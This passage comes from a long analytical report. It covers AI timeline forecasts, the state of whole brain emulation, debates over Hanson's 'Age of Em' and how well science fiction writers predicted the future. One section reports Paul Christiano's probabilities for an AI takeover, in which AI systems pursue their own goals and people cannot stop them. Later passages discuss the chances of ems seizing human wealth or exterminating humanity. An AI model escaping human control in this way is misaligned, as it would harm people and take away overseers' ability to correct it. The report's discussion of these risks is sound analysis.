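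Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software could cause an explosion without a large increase in computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that it could. He gives the lower probability, although he works for an AI company. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so his group's reputation depends partly on such forecasts. In Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group's members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

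Even Erdil's cautious view is much more radical than the survey's. He thinks there is about an even chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2040, his median date for full automation, whereas economists forecast 58% labour force participation in 2050. People might keep many jobs that machines could do, but it is hard to see why the economy would still be growing at 2.5%.

### When the radical change is a catastrophe

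Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, expects rapid progress but fears that people will lose control of AI. In a Toronto lecture included in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people cannot stop them. He thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon after.

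Christiano has given several probabilities that seem contradictory but describe different events:

| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year (September) | None stated | 4% |
| Catastrophic loss of control within three years (September) | None stated | 15% |
| AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within one year (November) | No slowing of development | 1 in 3 |
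| AI takeover (November) | Companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 1 in 2 |

The first two figures come from Gizmodo, as reported by Infobae. The third comes from Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). It covers only what AI could do, not whether it would try. Christiano gave the last figure in Toronto. He hopes the real risk is much lower because he expects companies and governments to take more care.

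These numbers are Christiano's personal judgements, since he says he has no mathematical model for them and no similar past events to compare them with. His argument about the near future depends on AI research speeding up as mathematics did. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he considers AI research messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

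His interests conflict. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose company would lose from the slowdown he recommends, but he also leads a research organisation that works on AI safety. Gizmodo noted that urgency helps some safety groups raise money, though it thought it would be cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

An AI takeover would be a radical change, but forecasts of economic growth could easily miss it. If someone gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe that wrecks the economy by 2030 but otherwise agreed with the economists in the survey, their median growth forecast for 2030 would be only about a third of a percentage point lower, because unlikely extremes have little effect on a median. The lower end of a forecast is more informative. The typical economist gave only a one-in-ten chance to average growth below 1% in the five years to 2030, which implies that they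 thought an economic collapse was unlikely. But a takeover need not cause a collapse, since measured output could keep rising if the AI systems in charge went on building factories and power stations for their own purposes.

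## How close is the emulation of a human brain?

Far fewer people work on whole brain emulation than on AI. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al.) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly towards it. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, but nobody has built a model that can do everything either animal does.

### What an emulation needs

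Building an emulation takes three kinds of work:

1. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, either with electrodes or by filming neurons that they have altered to glow when active. The recordings show how neurons respond to signals, and researchers can later test a model against them.
2. They map the connectome, the brain's neurons and the connections between them. This requires a dead brain. An electron microscope photographs it in slices tens of nanometres thick, software joins the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct the software's mistakes, which is known as proofreading.
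3. They write equations for how each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and for how its connections change as the animal learns. Even a simple model neuron can have 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, which researchers set using the map and the recordings.

A wiring map alone leaves many of these numbers unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on worms in which researchers stimulated individual neurons and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they are not wired to.

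A chatbot trained on someone's diary would be a simulation of the writer, because it would copy only outward behaviour. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would have whatever memory of the holiday the writer had.

The minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues propose is lower than Hanson's scenario requires. It covers accurate wiring, different cell types and the timing of signals, but a model could meet it without being able to learn, which would make it a poor worker. The project's leader, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a typical mouse or person but have no particular individual's memories. Hanson's ems are copies of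 particular trained workers, so a generic human emulation would still need an upbringing and an education before it could do their jobs.

### From worm to human

The table shows how far researchers have got with the five most studied species. The recordings and maps mostly come from different animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
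| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, from different worms | About half of all neurons | Crawl and respond to simple cues |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in feeding and grooming |
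| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Imitate small regions |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Run at full scale with guessed wiring |

Critics of emulation often point out that scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986 and still cannot emulate the worm. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record because they twist as they crawl and their neurons move out of place. This explains the delay, but a complete map has existed for 40 years without leading to an emulation.

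Zebrafish larvae may provide a better test because they are transparent. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same larva's brain, which researchers can use to check how well wiring predicts activity. The article also announces a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons, the largest map to date.

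The human simulation in the last row is less impressive than its size suggests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), at 1/120th the speed of a real brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of connections.

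### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest, assembled mostly from published work:

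| Part | Source | Role in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of about 140,000 neurons | The fly connectome of 2024 | Determined which model neurons affected which others |
| Brain model | Shiu and colleagues (2024) | Passed signals through the wiring, using very simple neurons |
| Model of vision | Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) | Produced visual activity that had little effect on behaviour |
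| Body and movement | NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body | Turned commands such as "walk" into leg movements |
| Connections between brain and body | Eon | Passed information in both directions every 15 milliseconds |

When the virtual fly touched sugar, Eon's software activated the brain model's taste neurons. The signals spread through the wiring, and the software read the activity of a few neurons known to control feeding, turning or walking, then sent a command to the body. Eon's staff chose the strength of many of these connections by hand.

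The fly model could not learn, and it largely lacked hormones and internal states such as hunger. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that it also lacked the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that coordinate a fly's legs. Software that had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies coordinated the legs instead. The critique argues that a few simple rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", could have produced much the same video. Andregg told Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that Eon could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. The new male map includes the nerve cord, but researchers still have to work out how its motor neurons connect to muscles.

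In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic movement can be misleading. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the model's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues expect that randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well.

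They did not test Eon's model, and its connections worked differently if Eon's account is right. But in both cases, software outside the connectome had learned to walk, so the walking reveals little about the brain model. An obvious test is to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and see whether behaviour gets worse. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had not released the code connecting brain and body, which outsiders would need for such a test.

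The 2024 brain model is the better evidence, because researchers checked its predictions about feeding and grooming against real flies. Its lead author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering and owns shares in the company. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

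### What it would cost to map a brain

In 2023, the research charity Wellcome estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain. According to Schons, it estimated $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, cites a further cost of about $800 million from the same report for aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer.

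Proofreading is expensive because it takes so many hours. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading the female fly brain took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated 100,000 person-years for a mouse brain, or about three hours per neuron. Even that estimate may be too low for the methods of the time. Schons puts proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

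According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's earlier estimate of $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. The non-profit E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that software could then follow a neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. They tested this on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is over 40,000 times larger.

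Schons puts the cost of a first mouse brain map at $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at either price. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still describes proofreading as the step that limits progress.

These figures give a rough cost for a human map if proofreading costs rise with the number of neurons, and imaging and computing costs rise with volume, as assumed in the table. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,800 times the volume.

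| Map and method | Imaging | Computing | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 2023 methods | $0.2–0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $7–21 billion | $8–22 billion |
| Human, 2023 methods | $0.6–0.8 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $9–26 trillion | $11–29 trillion |
| Human, 80 times less proofreading | $0.6–0.8 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $0.1–0.3 trillion | About $3 trillion |
| Human, with cheaper imaging and computing too | $0.06–0.08 trillion | $0.02–0.2 trillion | $0.1–0.3 trillion | $0.2–0.6 trillion |

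The last row uses Payne's estimates that light microscopes could cut imaging costs tenfold and better software could cut computing costs 10- to 100-fold. E11 develops these methods, so the estimates may be optimistic. Human neurons are also larger than mouse neurons and may take longer to proofread. Schons multiplies the cost of an automated mouse map by 1,000 to estimate that a first human map would cost about $100 billion.

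Even with better proofreading software, mapping a human brain would cost trillions of dollars unless imaging and computing also became cheaper. The images would fill 1 billion to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression, depending on the version of Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

### Recording may be harder than mapping

Money would help less with recording a living human brain. Optical methods can now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require about 17 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Recording capacity grew about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025, and at that pace, reaching 17 trillion would take another 50 years. Physical limits could make that impossible, since light does not reach far into brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

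Researchers would therefore probably have to infer how a person's neurons behaved from their shape, connections and molecules after death. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and recommend solving it first in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can compare the inferred activity with recordings. If it cannot be solved, even a perfect map might not be enough to recreate a particular person.

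### Published timelines

| Forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation, if electrical models of neurons are detailed enough | Before mid-century |
| Hanson, 2015 | Human emulation | Within roughly a century |
| Wellcome, 2023 | Mouse map | 2033–2038 |
| Payne, 2024 | Mouse map | By the end of 2029 |
| Eon, 2026 | Mouse emulation | By 2028 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or zebrafish emulation | 2029–2034 |
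| Schons, 2026 | Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Eon's date is hard to believe because it is earlier than even E11 expects anyone to have mapped the mouse brain. Schons's forecast for the fly is also contested. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community thought a true upload was probably decades away. It uses a higher standard, under which an upload must do everything the original fly could do. If that takes decades for a fly, a copy of a particular person by the late 2040s is very unlikely.

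The similar forecast from the Allen Institute is not independent, because one of its researchers co-wrote the report that Schons led. Another problem is that Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, less than his own estimate for the map alone, although he allows for costs ten times higher.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer could emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. They gave 2019 for simple neurons, 2033 for detailed electrical behaviour, and 2111 for individual molecules. In 2019, even the world's fastest supercomputer, which cost far more than $1 million, was too slow by their estimate to run the simple-neuron version. Computing has since become a smaller obstacle than the lack of biological data, but scientists still do not know how much detail is necessary.

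### Would advanced AI come first?

Advanced AI will probably arrive before human emulation. Even Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is several years after 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. Emulation could come first if AI stopped improving well short of human abilities, but emulation research also depends on AI to trace neurons and correct the resulting maps.

If advanced AI came first, it could speed up the remaining work on emulation. Schons doubts that it would speed up every stage, because researchers would still have to preserve, slice and stain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do this. If 30 years of work remained, and AI did three-quarters of it ten times as fast but could not speed up the other quarter, the work would take just under ten years. So if advanced AI arrived in the 2040s, emulation forecast for the 2070s could arrive in the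 2050s instead.

But advanced AI would also remove much of the economic reason to finish the work. Hanson's argument assumes that ems are the first machines able to replace most workers. If AI could already do those jobs, an em would have to compete with it on price. Schons estimates that running one human brain, with the simplest possible neurons, would take about 20,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour per GPU, that would be $40,000 an hour, so the cost would have to fall a thousandfold to match a worker paid $40 an hour. Better chips and software could eventually reduce the cost that much, but they would also make AI cheaper.

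Other reasons to build emulations would remain. Doctors could test treatments for brain diseases on them, and some people might pay a great deal for a chance to survive death. Some researchers hope that studying emulated brains would help them build AI that shares human values, although Schons has become less confident of this as AI has advanced. Ems could also do work that AI still could not, or for which customers insisted on a human mind. These uses might justify a few very expensive emulations, but a society of billions of ems would require them to be cheaper or better than AI at a large share of the economy's work.

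## What would life be like among emulated people?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world in which most emulated people, or "ems", live in a few hot, crowded cities made of computer hardware. They think much faster than humans and work most of the time, for little more than it costs to keep them running. Ordinary humans live elsewhere and support themselves with their investments. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap to run while other AI is still less than halfway to human abilities. That order of events now looks unlikely, but few people have worked out in such detail how a society would function if employers could copy their workers.

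### One new technology and familiar economics

Hanson changes one technology and works out the consequences using standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he simplifies by treating each em as a black box. Its owner can copy, pause or erase it, or change its speed, but cannot combine one person's skills with another's memories. He also assumes that many buyers and sellers compete and that governments regulate little. He describes the era after people have got used to it, because he thinks transitions are harder to predict. He describes what would happen if people did very little to prevent it, whether or not anyone would like the result.

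The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and friend of Hanson's, calls this "hard social science fiction" in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. In this genre, a writer may invent a technology but has to respect what social scientists know.

Hanson makes fairly modest claims for his method. In *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. Both figures would be hard to check because "usefully inform" has no obvious measure. Alexander also found the level of detail odd. Hanson spends two pages on how people of the far future might swear, and every extra detail lowers the chance that the whole picture is right.

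### From a copied worker to a monthly doubling

The scenario is a chain of inferences, and most steps rely on the ones before:

| Step | What Hanson infers | Theory or data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An employer trains one worker, then copies the result | How computer files work |
| Selection | Copies of about 1,000 people earn most of the wages | Competition, and studies of productive workers |
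| Wages | Most fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities | Supply and demand |
| Speed | A typical em runs 1,000 times as fast as a human | Computing costs, reaction times and the speed of light |
| Cities | Most ems live in a few very dense cities | Urban economics and the engineering of cooling |
| Growth | The economy doubles every month | Growth theory, factory output and past growth eras |

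Hanson's estimate of how fast ems would run illustrates how he reasons. He settles on 1,000 times human speed as a compromise. Human reactions take about a tenth of a second, so people don't notice shorter delays. For an em running 1,000 times as fast, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Because a signal has to go there and back, two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. Much faster ems would notice delays even within a city, while much slower ones would see their jobs change before they had finished a career.

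Virtual meetings also remove the traffic that limits the size of human cities. Ems can therefore crowd together much more than people do, although Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half of a city's volume.

The monthly doubling is harder to defend. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper, built a formal model that gives a much slower rate:

growth = (a + α × n + γ × c) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

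Here a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human workers, on other capital and on computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. If technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years (c = 35%), output grows 4.3% a year. Once computers can do all human work, α's 0.25 is added to γ. Growth then rises to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

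This growth would be explosive, but much slower than doubling every month. It also requires computers to keep getting cheaper at the same pace. If prices halved every four years instead, output would take nearly three years to double. Hanson chose these inputs to be conservative, and growth is faster in a version of the model where technology improves with experience. But the model also assumes that new machines are ready for use instantly and never wear out.

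Hanson bases his figure of a month on the pattern of past growth eras and on how quickly machines could copy themselves. Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes his example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. But the other half includes the electronics, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

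Caplan objects that zoning rules, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent such growth. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that both eventually overcame their obstacles. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answers that monthly doubling would require the economy to overcome new bottlenecks faster and faster. Even if ems exist, he calls one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling generous. That is too confident a claim about an economy nobody has seen. But the industrial economy took centuries to reach its present pace, and much less would have to go right for an economy to double every year or two than every month.

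### Why wages would fall

Suppose human workers earn $40 an hour and the cost of running an em has fallen to $4 an hour. The first employer to replace a worker with an em saves $36 an hour, so investors pay for more copies. As the workforce grows, each worker has less land and machinery to work with, so an extra hour of work is worth less. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to $4.

A standard production function shows how many copies this would take:

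Y = A × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

If technology and capital, including land, stay fixed, the wage is proportional to output per worker, and so to L^(−1/3), where L is the number of workers. The workforce has to grow a thousandfold for the wage to fall to a tenth of its old level. Output then rises a hundredfold, as do the total incomes of workers and of people who own capital.

If owners then build more machines, wages start to rise again, but new copies quickly bring them back down. Human wages rose after the Industrial Revolution because machines multiplied faster than people. With ems, workers would multiply faster than machines, which would return them to the world Thomas Malthus described in 1798, where population grows until wages only just support it.

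Skill would earn little extra, because employers could copy the best lawyer as easily as the best janitor and neither would be scarce. In the passages Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson expects wages to vary mainly with the cost of training. Employers would therefore use more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

The argument depends on copying being cheap and widely legal. If governments limited the number of ems, each one could be rich. Hanson doubts that governments could enforce such a limit, because they would have to inspect computers everywhere in the world.

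Sellers of labour also have to compete. In an exam answer on Econlib, Caplan considers a company with a patent on a perfect substitute for human workers. The company would limit supply to keep the price above cost, so wages would fall less than under competition. A "clan", Hanson's term for all the copies of one person, could do the same if its members were the only ems able to do a job.

Finally, enough ems have to be willing to be copied for such low pay, but they could be a small minority. If ten of 1,000 scanned people accepted, employers could fill every vacancy with copies of those ten. If only one accepted, that person's clan would have no competitors and could demand higher pay.

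### An em's working life

Even the poorest ems could live without hunger or dirt, in beautiful homes and healthy bodies, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little to produce. But they would have little time to enjoy these comforts. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it, partly because employers would choose to copy people who like working.

Much of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start when a working day begins and end or retire when it finishes. In the studies of tiredness that Hanson uses and Alexander quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so workers need a break after about an hour. Hanson therefore expects many spur tasks to last about that long.

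Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Each day, the plumber split into 1,000 copies, each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The copies spent over 99% of their combined running time working, but the surviving copy remembers a life of leisure.

The other 999 copies ended each day. Hanson compares them to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase the evening from memory. That person could think of the end of the party as death or as forgetting the evening. He predicts that most ems would think of it as forgetting, because employers would not copy those who thought of it as death.

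After a century or more of experience, ems would become too set in their ways to compete with younger copies. They could retire cheaply by slowing down. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at full speed costs ten cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, which 1% interest on $10 of savings would cover. It would experience about a week every 20 years. But Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, so this em would experience less than a day of it.

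Differences in speed would create social classes. The fastest ems would win arguments, manage others and have more time to think before each decision. Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, although the authorities would then have to monitor how fast each em ran.

He also expects ems to be more religious and more often married than people in rich countries today, because both traits are associated with higher productivity. That association is weak evidence, since a trait that helps a human keep a job for 40 years may not help a copy that exists for an hour.

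### What would happen to ordinary humans?

Humans would all have to retire at about the same time. They would own nearly everything at the start, and their investments could grow about as fast as the economy. If both doubled every month, $1,000 would become over $4 million in a year. Humans' share of the world's wealth would slowly fall, but the total would rise so quickly that most owners would still become very rich.

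People without investments would gain nothing from this. Hanson points out that many people own little besides their ability to work. Unless they had arranged beforehand for insurance or some way of sharing the gains, they would "be out of money and starve". He thinks some societies would make such arrangements and others would not, as in the past.

Supporting everyone would be affordable under his assumptions. After six months of monthly doubling, the economy would be 64 times as large, so a 1% tax would raise nearly two-thirds of the economy's original output. But most of the new output would be computer hardware, power and cooling, and governments would have to ensure that enough of it was food and housing. Most ems would also live in a few cities, so countries without such a city might have little to tax.

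Even a well-funded retirement would depend on ems respecting human property. Hanson thinks they might, for the same reasons that workers don't kill pensioners and take their savings. Ems would rely on the same laws and banks as humans and have social ties to them. Caplan finds this unconvincing because ems would live through so much history so quickly. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would be around 40% per calendar year.

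That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, ems would experience 1,000 years in a year, or 40 generations of 25 years, which gives 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and Hanson replies that he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. In a 2016 Econlib post about their debate, Caplan reported that Hanson had put the chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30%.

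For humans who kept their investments, life would be radically different by the checklist's standards. Paid work would nearly disappear, incomes would far more than quadruple, ems would outnumber human workers, and cheap ems in robot bodies could do the housework. This would all happen within a year or two. Hanson does not try to predict what would come next, so if the era began in 2050, his scenario would not cover life in 2053.

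### Would ems be docile slaves?

In his most important objection, Caplan expects owners to copy humble workaholics with little personal life and treat them as slaves. In a post clarifying his reasoning, he argues that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Ordinary slave owners cannot tell how much a person can do, and if they set the target too high, they punish people who were already doing their best. The owner of an em could test a few dozen copies under threat of death, learn exactly what they could achieve, and demand that much from all the other copies.

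His main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult, creative work quickly while fearing execution. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine, physical work, and that today's most productive people have other motives. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed people for their brains, the first ems would be copies of volunteers who expected decent treatment.

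Neither Caplan nor Hanson has good evidence about ems. Caplan relies on one example, while most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. The point about volunteers applies to the first copies, but not to later ones if owners break their promises. Hanson had also considered something like Caplan's outcome, writing in IEEE Spectrum that if docile minds proved the most productive, trillions of copies of a few very docile people might make up most of the robot world.

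Their disagreement affects much of the book. Caplan checked claims from a few pages in three of its six parts and judged about 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four claims on which he thought Caplan had misread him, quibbled over a word or given no verdict. He counted Caplan as disagreeing with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements depended on the premise that ems would be like robots. Without it, Caplan would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

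In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: A Succinct Assessment*, Caplan expects humans to stay rich and in charge if ems are docile, but to be in great danger if ems are like people. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they are not, their slavery would harm nobody.

### Would ems stay human?

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics but thinks competition would change ems much more than the small mental adjustments Hanson allows for. He points out that drugs can already sharpen attention or suppress sexual desire, and that owners could adjust an em's brain more precisely, without worrying about a body. If they controlled its feelings of reward, they could make it want only its current task. He fears this would lead towards an economy in which companies trade with one another and no human purpose remains.

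In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that many of the habits Alexander expects owners to remove are useful, because breaks raise productivity, wandering thoughts uncover hidden problems, and love and friendship help people cooperate. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person employers would copy unchanged.

In *Play Will Persist*, Hanson makes a similar argument about leisure. Foragers and farmers played even though they lived near subsistence, and young animals use an estimated 2% to 15% of their daily calories on play. Evolution would probably have removed a habit that takes this much energy if it had no benefit.

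These replies are persuasive for ems who manage others or design things over many years. They are much weaker for spurs, which Hanson expects to do most of the work. A copy that exists for one hour has little use for friendship or office politics, and its owner would have a strong reason to make it concentrate.

Alexander also doubted that ems would arrive before human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, so he calculated that two to four centuries of work remained. Alexander objected that Hanson had preferred these conversations to surveys of hundreds of researchers, whose estimates were generally under 50 years. AI's progress since 2016 has clearly supported Alexander's view.

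### Karnofsky's digital people

Hanson's scenario follows from strong competition and weak government. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), considers much the same technology but doesn't assume particular political conditions. He agrees that copying people could greatly speed up economic growth. It could also transform social science, because researchers could compare copies of the same person who had lived differently.

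Whoever ran a virtual world could control almost everything in it. Its inhabitants might live without disease or violence, or a ruler might exploit them and make rebellion impossible. Karnofsky therefore thinks it is very important whether digital people have legal rights. Hanson thinks rights would make less difference, since free emulated people would earn barely more than it costs to keep an enslaved one.

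Hanson and Karnofsky also consider very different periods. Hanson expects little space travel during the em era, because investors could earn far more at home in the year a trip to Mars would take. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky describes a stable digital civilisation that might eventually spread across the galaxy. Hanson's scenario also requires ems to arrive before AI, whereas Karnofsky argues in the *Digital People FAQ* that advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people.

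He also disagrees with Caplan about consciousness. The article *Digital people: biology versus silicon* quotes his view that accurate enough simulations of humans would be conscious for the same reasons humans are. If so, mistreating a trillion copies would be a larger moral disaster than any before it. Karnofsky's range of outcomes is easier to accept than Hanson's single scenario, but it rules out far fewer possibilities.

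### Which conclusions apply to AI workers?

Much of Hanson's economics would apply to any machine that could replace a worker. A company can train an AI system once and copy it, factories can make the hardware quickly, and the gains go to owners of capital. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument about wages with a production function like the one above. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because nobody has to find a person willing to be copied. But a few companies own the most capable systems, and if they limited supply or charged far above cost, wages would fall more slowly, as in Caplan's patent example.

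Hanson's social predictions about ems carry over poorly to AI systems. AI systems do not need sleep or retirement, and his reasons for expecting clans, marriage and religion depend on ems having human minds, as do his hopes that ems would feel grateful to humans. Humans living on their investments among AI workers would have to rely on law and on how well companies had trained those systems.

The change might also be less sudden with AI than with ems. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares machines to a rising sea that gradually covers the tasks people do best. Ems would have roughly human abilities at everything, so once they became cheap, they would take over a wide range of jobs almost at once. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it could replace programmers years before it replaced nurses. In the meantime, better machines could raise the wages of people whose work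 they could not yet do.

Some of that work might never disappear. Hanson also ran his growth model with a few jobs reserved for humans, such as personal service for customers who want a real person. If the weight of human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages would then rise with the economy, although they might first fall as people from other jobs competed for the remaining work.

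## How often have long-range predictions about technology and society come true?

Nobody can check Hanson's scenario or the forecasts for 2050 yet, but many predictions made 30 or more years ago have reached their target dates. Several researchers have scored such predictions and often find that between a third and a half came true, but the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. Published scores for the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, range from 7% to 86%.

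### Three science fiction writers

Sceptics about AI forecasts often ask how well earlier thinkers predicted the future. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study that Karnofsky commissioned from a small firm, Arb Research, to answer them. It covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories, and choosing people famous for their forecasts would have favoured those who had been lucky. Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction.

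The scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated how surprising it would have been at the time, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). They also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its effects on the economy or culture. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and, like Karnofsky's percentages, leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Surprising" means a rating of 4 or 5.

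| Correct predictions | All | What technology could do | Effects on economy or culture | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

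In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones. He wrongly expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did worse than his 32% success rate suggests, because many of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would have conquered it, which guaranteed that one of the two would be correct.

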